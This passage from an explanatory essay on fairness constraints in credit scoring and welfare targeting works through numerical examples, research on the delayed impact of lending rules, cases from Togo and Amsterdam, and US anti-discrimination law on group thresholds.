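The result can fail badly without these conditions. If group B had 4,000 applicants and group A 1,000, the equal-opportunity rule with the fewest recorded mistakes would refuse everyone in both groups. If the wrong labels fell only on repayers who look good, just 60% of group B's recorded repayers would look good. To match group A's 80%, the lender might then also approve half of group B's weaker applicants, only 20% of whom would repay. And if the records are right and the groups do differ, the constraint only reduces accuracy, as in the last column of the table.

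*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to more kinds of data, bias and fairness constraint. Its general version for equal opportunity still requires the most accurate rule to already be fair.

Blum and Stangl say that parity does not recover the best rule. In their example, half of each group would repay and the best rule predicts this perfectly, but half of group B's repayers are missing from the records. The best rule then approves half of the people on record in group A but only a third in group B, so it appears to violate parity. Among everyone who applied, it approves half of each group, so a lender can avoid this mistake by checking parity on its applicants instead of the surviving records.

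They report similar trouble when labels are wrong, but parity would work in the example with 4,000 applicants, because wrong labels do not change how many people a rule approves and the best rule there approves half of each group. So parity and equal opportunity both correct for the wrong labels in that case, and both rely on the groups being equally likely to repay.

A lender that knew how the data were biased could correct them directly. In the same example, counting each of group B's recorded repayers three times would restore the right rule. Blum and Stangl show that this kind of correction can fail when some records are missing and others are wrong.

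### Two worlds with the same records

The last two columns of the table describe different worlds, but the lender's records are the same in both. Hardt and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary worlds, for which they worked out exact figures.

Hardt and colleagues describe two worlds in which scores, groups and repayments have exactly the same joint distribution. In the first, lenders can observe a measure of financial behaviour that averages 1 among people who would repay and −1 among people who would default, whichever group they belong to. But 88% of group A would repay, compared with 12% of group B, so the best score adds 1 to this measure for people in group A and subtracts 1 for people in group B. In the second, group A is richer and the best score is wealth alone, with wealth distributed so that the two worlds match.

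| Applicant | Score | Chance of repaying | If behaviour and group matter | If only wealth matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 2.5 | 99% | Behaviour 1.5, plus 1 for the group | Wealth 2.5 |
| From group B | 0.5 | 73% | Behaviour 1.5, minus 1 for the group | Wealth 0.5 |

A lender with a threshold of 0.8 approves the first applicant and refuses the second in either world. If behaviour and group matter, it has refused someone because of their group, even though their behaviour was just as good. If only wealth matters, it has refused someone for being poorer. Equalized odds would give both applicants a score of 1.5. That treats equal behaviour equally if behaviour and group matter, but if only wealth matters, it treats two people with very different wealth alike.

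No test based only on scores, groups and repayments can distinguish the two worlds, and the applicants' other data may not help either. Hardt and colleagues describe a data set in which wealth always equals behaviour plus the group adjustment, and both explanations fit it. Choosing between them requires knowing what causes repayment. A lender could investigate this by giving money to some applicants at random and checking whether more of them repaid than the others.

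### What would settle the question

A lender can learn about people just below its threshold by lending to a random sample of them. In the five-band example, the sample would come from group B's 0.74 band. With 400 such loans, the measured repayment rate would be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, which is close enough to tell 74% from 80%. If the estimate of 0.74 is right, the test would cost 120 units, a fifth of the profit of the lender in the example, which has only 2,000 applicants. For a lender with 200,000 similar applicants, it would cost 0.2% of profit.

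Blattner and Nelson used bank regulation in place of a lottery. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators check whether banks lend in poorer areas, at fixed intervals that do not depend on local conditions. Banks lend more in those areas shortly before an exam, so some people get loans they would otherwise have been refused. If ten extra loans lead to three extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30%.

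Their sample included 2,324 banks that went through such exams. Among marginal borrowers who refinanced a mortgage, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of the others defaulted. These similar rates suggest that banks held both groups to about the same standard, as defenders of a single threshold would want. But we cannot infer from them how often people further below the threshold would have defaulted, and parity might require lending to those people too.

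A random sample also shows only whether people repay on the terms the lender offers. To find out whether a high interest rate causes defaults, the lender would have to vary the rate at random as well.

People with thin files need more borrowing history, but Blattner and Nelson warn that the problem can perpetuate itself, since people refused credit today have less on file when they next apply. Random loans near the threshold would help here too, because every loan adds to a borrower's file. But about a quarter of borrowers in the 0.74 band would default, which would lower their scores and leave them with the kind of file that gives lenders their least accurate predictions.

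## What happens to borrowers after parity is imposed

Under parity, lenders approve group B applicants whom a profit-maximising lender would refuse, and some of these borrowers will default. A default lowers the borrower's credit score and makes the next lender less likely to approve them. Whether parity helps the group therefore depends on what borrowers gain by repaying, what they lose by defaulting, and what would have happened to them without the loan.

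### How extra loans change a group's scores

Liu and colleagues model one round of lending. Repaying raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it by more, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, so the expected change for a borrower with repayment probability p is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

The borrower's expected change in score is zero when p is 2/3, so the borrower has a break-even point too. Liu and colleagues assume that this point is lower than the lender's, because a lender risks the whole sum to earn only the interest. If so, an unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score. Parity can lower it, because it can make the lender approve people below the lender's break-even point.

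The table shows the average change in score across all 1,000 people in group B of the five-band example, for two sizes of default penalty.

| Group B's approval rate | Default costs 150 points | Default costs 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +14.5 | +11.6 |
| 45% (one threshold at 0.8) | +22.3 | +14.6 |
| 55% (cheapest parity) | +23.9 | +12.4 |
| 70% | +26.4 | +9.0 |
| 75% (parity by raising group B only) | +25.7 | +5.3 |
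| 100% | +21.9 | −13.5 |

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in score against the approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. It starts at zero, where the lender approves nobody. The lender approves the safest people first, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. It peaks where the next borrower is at the borrowers' break-even point, and falls after that.

A lending rule brings a group relative improvement if the group's average score ends up higher than it would under the unconstrained lender, relative harm if it ends up lower, and active harm if it falls below its starting level. With the 150-point penalty, group B sees relative improvement at any approval rate between 45% and 97.5%. With the 300-point penalty, any approval rate above 45% brings relative harm, and active harm begins at 82%.

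Parity also affects group A's scores. With the 150-point penalty, group A's average rises by 40.7 points under a single threshold and by 32.9 under the cheapest parity rule. The gap between the groups grows by 18.4 points under a single threshold and by 9.0 under parity. More than four-fifths of that difference comes from the loans group A loses under parity, and the rest comes from group B's average, which is 1.7 points higher under parity.

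### Results on US credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores described earlier, treating white people as 82% of the population and Black people as 18%. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, parity led to so many loans that the average score among Black people fell. A single threshold and equal opportunity had similar effects on Black people's scores, and neither lowered the average.

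When a default cost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, no rule lent enough to do active harm. The lender's break-even repayment probability rises from 0.80 to 0.91, which lowers the most profitable common approval rate. An unconstrained lender also refuses more people who would gain from a loan, so extra approvals are more likely to help.

Group size also matters, because the cheapest parity rule moves a smaller group's threshold further and can take that group past the peak of its curve. If group B supplies only 200 of the 2,000 applicants in the five-band example, its approval rate rises to 75%. Compared with a single threshold, this raises the group's average score by 3.4 points if a default takes 150 points off a borrower's score, but lowers it by 9.4 points if a default takes off 300.

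Liu and colleagues found that parity does active harm in some settings where equal opportunity helps, and that the reverse is true in others. Equal opportunity can even lead a lender to make fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint, if the group contains both very safe and very risky people. Parity never reduces lending to a group that starts with the lower approval rate.

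The simulation may exaggerate the harm from extra loans. Its repayment probabilities count defaults on any account, and many of those would have happened without the new loan. At a credit score of 620, a loan is expected to raise the borrower's score by 34.5 points if defaults on any account are counted, but by 70.5 if only defaults on the new loan are. Liu and colleagues also chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default rather than estimating them from data.

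One proposal is to drop the fairness constraint and choose the approvals that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. If the lender in the five-band example will give up 70 units of profit, the cost of the cheapest parity rule, it could lend to 233 more people in group B's 0.74 band and leave group A's approvals unchanged. Group B's average score would rise by 26.1 points, compared with 23.9 under that parity rule, and its approval rate would reach 68%, against 75% for group A. This works only if the lender knows how loans affect borrowers.

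### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

People may apply to the same lender more than once, and the lender's earlier decisions can change their scores. Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer rule could be more profitable when this happens.

A lender expects neither profit nor loss on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.8, the break-even point. If repaying would raise her chance of repaying the next loan to 0.84, that loan would be worth an expected 0.2 units to the lender. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Approving her now therefore adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units to expected future profit, while refusing her adds nothing.

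Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves her, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused her. Under that condition, when applicants return, some fairer rule does at least as well as the unconstrained rule for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, and better for at least one of them. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the condition holds whenever repayment raises scores. The proof uses the Rawlsian standard, which never lowers any group's approval rate.

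The test used 500,000 simulated applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black, with scores drawn from the same 2003 data. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. The lender gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means considering only profit. For each reward for repaying, the table gives the weight below which some fairer rule was at least as good for both sides. The threshold for Black applicants started at about 655, and the one for white applicants did not change.

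| Points gained by repaying | Weight on fairness | Threshold for Black applicants | Lowest repayment probability the lender accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | about 0.70 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | about 0.51 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | about 0.32 |

The last column is calculated from the weights. Black applicants make up 12% of the pool, so a lender with a weight of 0.19 will accept an expected loss of up to 0.19 / (0.81 × 0.12), or about 2 units, on one more loan to a Black applicant. It will therefore lend to a Black applicant whose probability of repaying is as low as about 0.51, well below its break-even point of 0.83.

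These losses matter because the comparison counts only the profit from returning applicants, not what the lender lost on their first loans. The omission is harmless near the break-even point but not further below it. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's repayment probability by 10 percentage points, and the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If the lender counts both loans, it should lend down to a repayment probability of about 0.76. At 0.74, it expects to lose 0.30 on the first loan and recover only 0.15 on the next. A lender that expected many later loans could accept lower probabilities.

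The effect on borrowers depends on what a refusal does to their credit scores. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that it lowers a score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assume no effect. If repaying adds 75 points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with a repayment probability above 0.67 if refusal has no effect, or above 0.44 if it lowers the score by 50 points. The weakest borrowers the lender accepts in that setting have a repayment probability of about 0.51, so a loan leaves them worse off than a refusal under Liu and colleagues' assumption but better off under Valdrighi and colleagues'.

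Under the egalitarian standard, which corresponds to parity, the lender instead did best with no weight on fairness. To equalise approval rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4, and so lost borrowers who would have repaid and come back as better risks. White applicants were the large majority, so this loss outweighed the gain from Black applicants.

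The five-band example has the same problem even with equal groups. Suppose again that repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by 10 percentage points, and that anyone who defaults gets no second loan. The 100 extra loans in group B add about 15 units to second-round profit. The 200 refusals in group A reduce it by about 118 units, because most of those people would have returned with a 94% chance of repaying.

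Harm to borrowers can also improve a lender's results if the lender measures them by accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a case in which scores fall by 150 points after a default and never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's accuracy improved.

If a lender twice refuses a borrower with a 48% chance of repaying, the second refusal is a mistake 48% of the time. If it instead approves her first application and she defaults, her chance of repaying might drop to 20%, and refusing her next time would then be a mistake only 20% of the time. The lender has made her easier to classify by making her worse off, and the extra approvals have not increased its profit.

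### Many rounds of lending

A single round of lending cannot show whether gains and losses build up. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations by D'Amour and others at Google that ran the lending model for 100 steps. The simulations compared a profit-maximising lender with one that met equal opportunity at every step, but did not test parity.

Equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group many more loans but also widened the gap in average scores. Srinivasan points out that one could call the group better or worse off, depending on whether one counts loans or scores. Borrowers also benefit from using the money, so the score gap alone is not enough to judge whether the group is better off.

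The simulations also showed that meeting equal opportunity at every step does not guarantee it over the whole period. The same is true of parity. Suppose a lender approves 80% of each group in one year and 40% of each in the next. If 900 people from group A apply in the first year and 100 in the second, while 100 from group B apply in the first and 900 in the second, the lender approves 76% of group A overall and 44% of group B. A group that tends to apply when credit is tight can therefore have a much lower approval rate overall, even if the lender satisfies parity every year.

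Other models do not yield a general answer either. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) reviews work by Zhang and others in which the lender cannot observe people's true qualifications. Whether a fairness constraint later helped or harmed a group depended on the details of the case. The review also describes a model by Heidari and others of how to allocate opportunities such as college places. In that model, the policy that is best for the current generation gives no preference to the disadvantaged group, so the case for preference depends on taking later generations into account.

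### Whether lower thresholds weaken the incentive to qualify

In the models above, people's chances of repaying change only because of what lenders do. People may also prepare differently if they expect an easier or harder threshold. The classic analysis of this effect is Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), which studies employers who see a worker's group and test result but not whether the worker has the skills for a better job.

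Workers decide beforehand whether to acquire the skills. The benefit is the value of the job multiplied by how much the skills raise the chance of getting it. This benefit is zero if the standard is so high that nobody meets it or so low that everybody does.

In an invented example, skilled workers pass a test 40% of the time, unskilled workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 1 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 2 by promoting an unskilled one, so it promotes only workers who are at least 67% likely to be skilled. Every worker values the job at 0.8, and workers' costs of acquiring the skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

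If employers promote people with unclear results, the skills raise the chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That is worth 0.64, so 64% of workers acquire them. A worker with an unclear result then has an 84% chance of being skilled, and employers are right to promote. If employers promote only those who pass, the skills are worth 0.32 and 32% of workers acquire them. The chance that a worker with an unclear result is skilled is then only 59%, and employers are right to refuse. Two identical groups can end up with different levels of skill because employers expect them to differ.

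Suppose the government requires equal promotion rates, and group B, which employers distrust, is a tenth of the workforce. Employers promote 71% of group A, and to match that rate in group B they have to promote some people who fail the test. This weakens group B's incentive to acquire the skills. The skilled share of group B settles at 36%, and employers promote 44% of its members who fail. Without the requirement, employers would promote people with unclear results only if at least 40% of the group were skilled, so group B would lose its gains if the requirement ended.

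Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium and show that the requirement can even leave the group less skilled than before. They also show that it can remove the stereotype. As a rough rule, it does so if the test reveals little about skills, or if acquiring skills is a poor investment for the average worker even when incentives are strongest.

Parity in lending can likewise strengthen some incentives and weaken others. Suppose applicants in the five-band example can move up one band by paying off old debts. Under a single threshold of 0.8, the 250 people in group B's 0.74 band have a strong reason to do so. If parity lets them borrow without moving up, they have less reason to pay off those debts, but the 300 people at 0.60 could now qualify by moving up one band. The total effect depends on how many people are just below each threshold and how hard it is for them to improve. Borrowers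 also have reasons to improve their finances that are unrelated to the threshold, such as a lower interest rate, so the effect may be smaller than in Coate and Loury's model.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the decision-maker change the rewards or penalties attached to a decision as well as who receives it. Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict when base rates differ between groups. Their procedure first equalises the groups' error rates, partly by randomising decisions, and then adjusts each group's rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. Equalized odds also produces equal approval rates when base rates are equal, so a lender would achieve statistical parity as well.

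However, the same decision may then have different consequences in different groups. A lender might have to offer group B cheaper loans than group A so that the same share of each group repays. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, and show that in many circumstances the consequences can be equal too. Their model treats behaviour as a choice, which suits tax compliance better than loan repayment. Better terms may not stop someone who has lost a job from defaulting, although lower monthly payments could still prevent some defaults.

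### How far the assumptions match real borrowers

The most direct evidence so far is Blattner and Nelson's finding that 6.9% of marginal minority borrowers who refinanced a mortgage defaulted. If a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, as Liu and colleagues assume, a group with that default rate would gain about 59 points on average. These loans therefore belong on the rising part of the curve, where lending to more of the group raises its average score.

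People who refinance are a favourable sample because they have already passed a lender's screening for their existing mortgage. The credit-score simulations involve loans to people much more likely to default.

A default rate also does not measure the loan's effect on borrowers. Suppose 26 of 100 borrowers at 0.74 default on the new loan, and 15 of 100 similar people whom the lender refused fall behind on some other debt. With the same point values, the borrowers' scores rise by an average of 16.5 points and the refused applicants' scores fall by an average of 22.5. The average benefit of the loan compared with refusal is then 39 points, more than twice the estimate from a model that assumes refusals are harmless. If the loan also made some borrowers miss payments on other debts, the benefit would be smaller.

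A lender can try to learn these effects from its own records instead of assuming them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses data on how past applicants fared after a decision, such as their savings rate two years later. The method reweights those outcomes to estimate what they would have been under a new model. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 10% of the time and the new one would approve them 40% of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts four times.

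The method then tests whether the new model would leave the protected group's average outcome above a chosen level, such as the average under the old model. If the data do not support this with the required confidence, the method returns no model. The guarantee holds only if the effects of loans have not changed since the lender collected the data, which is hard to ensure when outcomes take years to observe.

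The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A lender with a fixed threshold of 0.8 therefore cannot use the method for applicants who score 0.74 until it has lent to a random sample of them and tracked both the borrowers and the applicants it refused.

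## Benefit allocation under a fixed budget

A lender can make every loan it expects to profit from, but many public programmes can serve only a fixed number of people, usually written k. Suppose a city has 900 rent grants and 2,000 applicants. It estimates each applicant's chance of being in serious need and gives the grants to the 900 with the highest estimates. Its utility is the number of people in serious need who receive a grant.

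The city's cut-off is the estimate for the last person to get a grant, not a break-even point. An applicant with an estimate of 0.7 might therefore get a grant this year but miss out next year if more people apply. Any grant the city moves to one group has to come from the other.

### Equal award rates with 900 grants

In this example each group has 1,000 applicants.

| Chance of being in need | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
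|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 200 |

Ranking by need gives all 900 grants to the top two bands, so the award rates are 30% in group A and 60% in group B. A lender under parity can search for the most profitable common rate, but the city has no such choice, because 900 grants for 2,000 people means 45% of each group. It has to take 150 grants from people in group B at 0.7 and give them to people in group A at 0.4. The cost is

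places moved × (average chance of need among those who lose a place − average among those who gain one)

which is 150 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 45 fewer people in need reached. The table adds equal opportunity, which here means giving grants to the same share of the people in need in each group.

| Rule | Grants to A and B | People in need reached | Share of A's and B's people in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
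| Ranking by need | 300, 600 | 710 | 59%, 83% |
| Equal opportunity | 407, 493 | 678 | 70%, 70% |
| Statistical parity | 450, 450 | 665 | 74%, 65% |

With a fixed aid budget, statistical parity reduces the number of grants to the group with more people in need. Aid scores measure hardship, so a disadvantaged group usually has higher scores and loses awards under parity. In lending, such a group usually has lower scores and gains approvals.

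The loss of 45 depends on the estimates being right. If officials had under-recorded hardship in group A, and its applicants estimated at 0.4 had a 0.7 chance of being in need, moving the grants would cause no loss.

Parity also reaches as many people in need as ranking does when need is spread in proportion to group size. If group A had the same number of people in each band as group B, ranking would give both groups the same award rate at any budget, with a lottery to settle ties. Parity can also match ranking at one budget and reach fewer people in need at another. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Group A has 100 people with a 0.9 probability of need and 350 with a 0.7 probability, while group B has 300 and 150. With 900 grants, ranking gives grants to 45% of each group. With 400, it gives them to 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and parity would reach 340 people in need instead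 of 360.

### Being chosen for help and being chosen for a check

Agencies also rank people to decide whose claims to check for error or fraud. Being selected is then a burden, which changes which mistake matters most. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that the main concern should be missing people in need when a programme gives help, and selecting people wrongly when it is punitive. Some selections both help and burden people, such as a housing inspection that protects the tenant and burdens the landlord.

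The usual measures of parity can mislead when selection is a burden. Suppose an agency checks 4% of one group's claims and 2% of another's. The favourable decision is not to check a claim, and the two groups receive it for 96% and 98% of their claims. The ratio of those rates is 0.98, so the agency easily passes a four-fifths test even though it checks the first group's claims at twice the rate of the second's.

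Equal check rates are easier to defend where fraud is rare. If 3% of claims are fraudulent and a model finds fraud three times as often as random checks would, 91 of every 100 checks still fall on innocent people. Equalising check rates then comes close to equalising the rates of checks on innocent people. Choosing claims at random would satisfy parity exactly, but 100 checks would find three fraudulent claims instead of nine.

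### Cash aid in Togo

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes work that helped the government of Togo choose who should get emergency cash during the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes and could pay only 29% of the people who registered in the country's 100 poorest districts.

The programme paid people through their phones, so the researchers ranked phone subscribers by poverty. They surveyed 8,915 subscribers about their possessions and living conditions and used the answers to calculate a poverty score for each. They then trained a model to predict that score from phone records, such as the timing of calls, the places people called from and their use of mobile money. The model estimated a score for every other subscriber, and the programme paid those ranked poorest.

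Aiken and colleagues tested how many of the poorest 29% would receive aid under the phone model's ranking. There were as many places as poor people, so each place given to someone better off left out one poor person. The phone model missed 53% of the poorest, compared with 59% to 78% for the other methods available to the government, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. In a simulated national programme, the phone model missed 50%, while an up-to-date household survey of the whole population would have missed 37%.

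Many eligible people were never ranked. Only about 40% tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed. Registration took four attempts on average. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone.

Aiken and colleagues tested what they call demographic parity, but they did not compare award rates directly. For each group they calculated

share of the group selected − share of the group among the poorest 29%

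If 40% of a group is poor, 40% of its members should therefore get aid. In the rent-grant example, ranking by need gives −9 points for group A and +2 for group B, while equal award rates give +6 and −13. Whether a programme satisfies "demographic parity" can thus depend on which version the auditor uses.

None of the tested methods passed the parity test exactly, and those that selected whole areas had the largest gaps. The phone model did not systematically exclude women more often than men, but the test covered only households with an active phone, so it could not detect exclusion caused by not having one. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a rural area are equally poor and the programme pays 29% of phone owners of each sex, it pays 206 men and 96 women, because fewer women own phones. The real gap was probably smaller, because people could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone.

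### Four programmes that equalised the chance of help

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how much a fairness correction reduces accuracy when the number of places is fixed. They used one public dataset and three projects they had carried out with public agencies.

| Programme | Places | What the model predicted | How common it was | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Jail booking within a year | 12% | Race |
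| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | Safety violation within a year | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | 10,000 | Not returning to school | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| Advice for school fundraising projects, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | Missing the funding goal | 24% | School poverty |

The researchers tested equal opportunity rather than parity, equalising recall (the share of people in need whom the programme reaches) across groups. They set a separate threshold for each group so that recall was equal and the programme still filled exactly k places. They then applied each group's number of places to a later period, as a working agency would have to.

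Before the correction, the outreach programme reached about 50% more of the white people in need than of the other people in need, and the disparity in the pupil programme was as high as 250%. The correction removed most of these disparities. Precision, the share of selected people who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, and no change was statistically significant.

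The formula for the loss from moving places may explain this. If an agency moves 40 of 500 places from people with a 0.60 chance of being in need to people with a 0.58 chance, it reaches about one fewer person in need. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that small programmes lose this little because people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to be in need as people just above it. They expect a larger loss in programmes with more places or in groups whose need is harder to predict. Parity could also lead to a larger loss than equal recall, as in the rent-grant example, because it ignores differences in need between the groups.

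### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, for choosing which welfare applicants to investigate. It scored applications and sent the riskiest to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated together. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefit claims but leaving out gender, nationality and age.

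Amsterdam tried to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm, but the first version was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares that version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
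| Wrongly flagged, among applicants not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Statistical parity concerns the first row. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but this does not give innocent applicants in the two groups the same chance of being flagged. The figures imply that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, an innocent applicant would have a 37% chance of being flagged in the non-Dutch group and a 28% chance in the Dutch group.

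To correct the bias, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The share of wrongly flagged applicants became almost the same for the two groups. But the reliability of a flag now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and that gap grew.

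In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the cut-off for flagging was probably too low. A higher cut-off could have reduced the flags but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

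Chance might explain some of the reversal. With 800 men and 800 women, a 22% difference would be within the range of chance if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, but not if it wrongly flagged 30%. In its evaluation, summarised on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the city judged the bias analysis inconclusive. It also found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the journalists found it no better than caseworkers. Both findings are uncertain unless caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, and the published accounts disagree about whether they did.

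The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the model from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

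### Benefit checks since Amsterdam

In October 2026 a British MP asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic. The minister replied that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But without rates for each group, outsiders cannot test for parity or apply the measure Amsterdam used.

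Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) examines such systems in nine countries and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security. Its main objection is that profiling puts people under suspicion because they resemble past offenders, not for anything they have done. Equalising the rates does not answer that objection. However, a caseworker who follows a hunch also judges people by resemblance, so a ban on models would need to come with random checks or checks triggered by specific evidence. The objection is weaker against ranking people for help. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people entitled to assistance who had not applied.

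### Which lessons carry over to loans

A lender short of capital is in much the same position as the city with its rent grants. Suppose the lender in the five-band example can fund only 600 loans. To maximise profit, it lends to all 400 people with a 0.96 chance of repaying and to half of the 400 people with a 0.90 chance, chosen by lottery. It approves 42.5% of group A and 17.5% of group B and earns 420 units. Under parity it approves 30% of each group and earns 405. Parity therefore reduces profit by 3.6%, compared with 11.7% when the lender has all the capital it wants. The reduction is smaller because even the weakest of the new borrowers has a 0.84 chance of repaying.

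The small losses of precision that Rodolfa and colleagues found would matter more to a lender than to an outreach programme. If precision falls by one percentage point, a programme with 500 places gives five more of them to people who did not need them, whereas each extra default costs a lender the gain on several good loans. A grant to the wrong person wastes money, but unlike a loan, it cannot harm the recipient by leaving them in default.

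The problems with testing apply more directly to lending. A lender that compares approval rates among its applicants will miss people who never apply, just as the test in Togo excluded people without phones. A lender that corrects its model using last year's applicants may find, as Amsterdam did, that the gap between groups reappears or reverses with new applicants.

Lenders also choose some applicants for scrutiny, for example by asking for extra proof of income. If a lender asks 40% of group B and 20% of group A for this proof and then approves the same share of each group, its approvals satisfy statistical parity, but applicants in group B are twice as likely to be asked for it.

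## What the law allows a lender to do

A US lender can break the law by treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which is called disparate treatment. It can sometimes also break the law through disparate impact, when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if the lender did not intend it. Setting a separate threshold for each group, the usual way to reach parity, invites a claim of disparate treatment, but leaving the gap in approval rates alone has risked a claim of disparate impact.

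The two most important federal statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing and home loans.

### Why group thresholds are risky

Under the parity rule that costs the lender least, the lender in the five-band example refuses some people in group A who are safer than people it accepts in group B. If the groups are races, a refused applicant can show that the lender would have approved him if he were of the other race. Wanting to help group B is not a defence, except under the special programmes described below. Equal opportunity and equalized odds usually need a different threshold for each group too, so they carry the same legal risk.

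Regulation B is the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the version in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a statistically sound scoring system may use, and it must not count against elderly applicants. The Bureau's commentary also forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies if the lender designs or applies them to favour or disfavour a group. That wording seems to rule out the occupation rule described earlier, because the lender would use occupation to favour group B.

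Choosing between models that leave out race is a harder case. The lender uses group data only to test the models, and then scores every applicant with the same one. In the nearest Supreme Court ruling, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races when designing a test. A lender that compares models before scoring anyone resembles an employer designing a test, while one that rescores people it has already approved looks more like New Haven.

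### How the disparate-impact test works

A disparate-impact case has three steps.

1. The applicant shows that a particular policy falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well.

The unconstrained lender in the five-band example would probably lose at the first step, because its ratio of approval rates is only 0.6. At the second step, it can cite profit as a justification, since it expects to lose money on every loan below its threshold.

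At the third step, the applicant might propose a threshold of 0.74 for everyone. That would cut the lender's profit from 600 to 480, so it does not meet the lender's need as well. Group thresholds would reduce profit by less, but a court is unlikely to order them because they are themselves disparate treatment.

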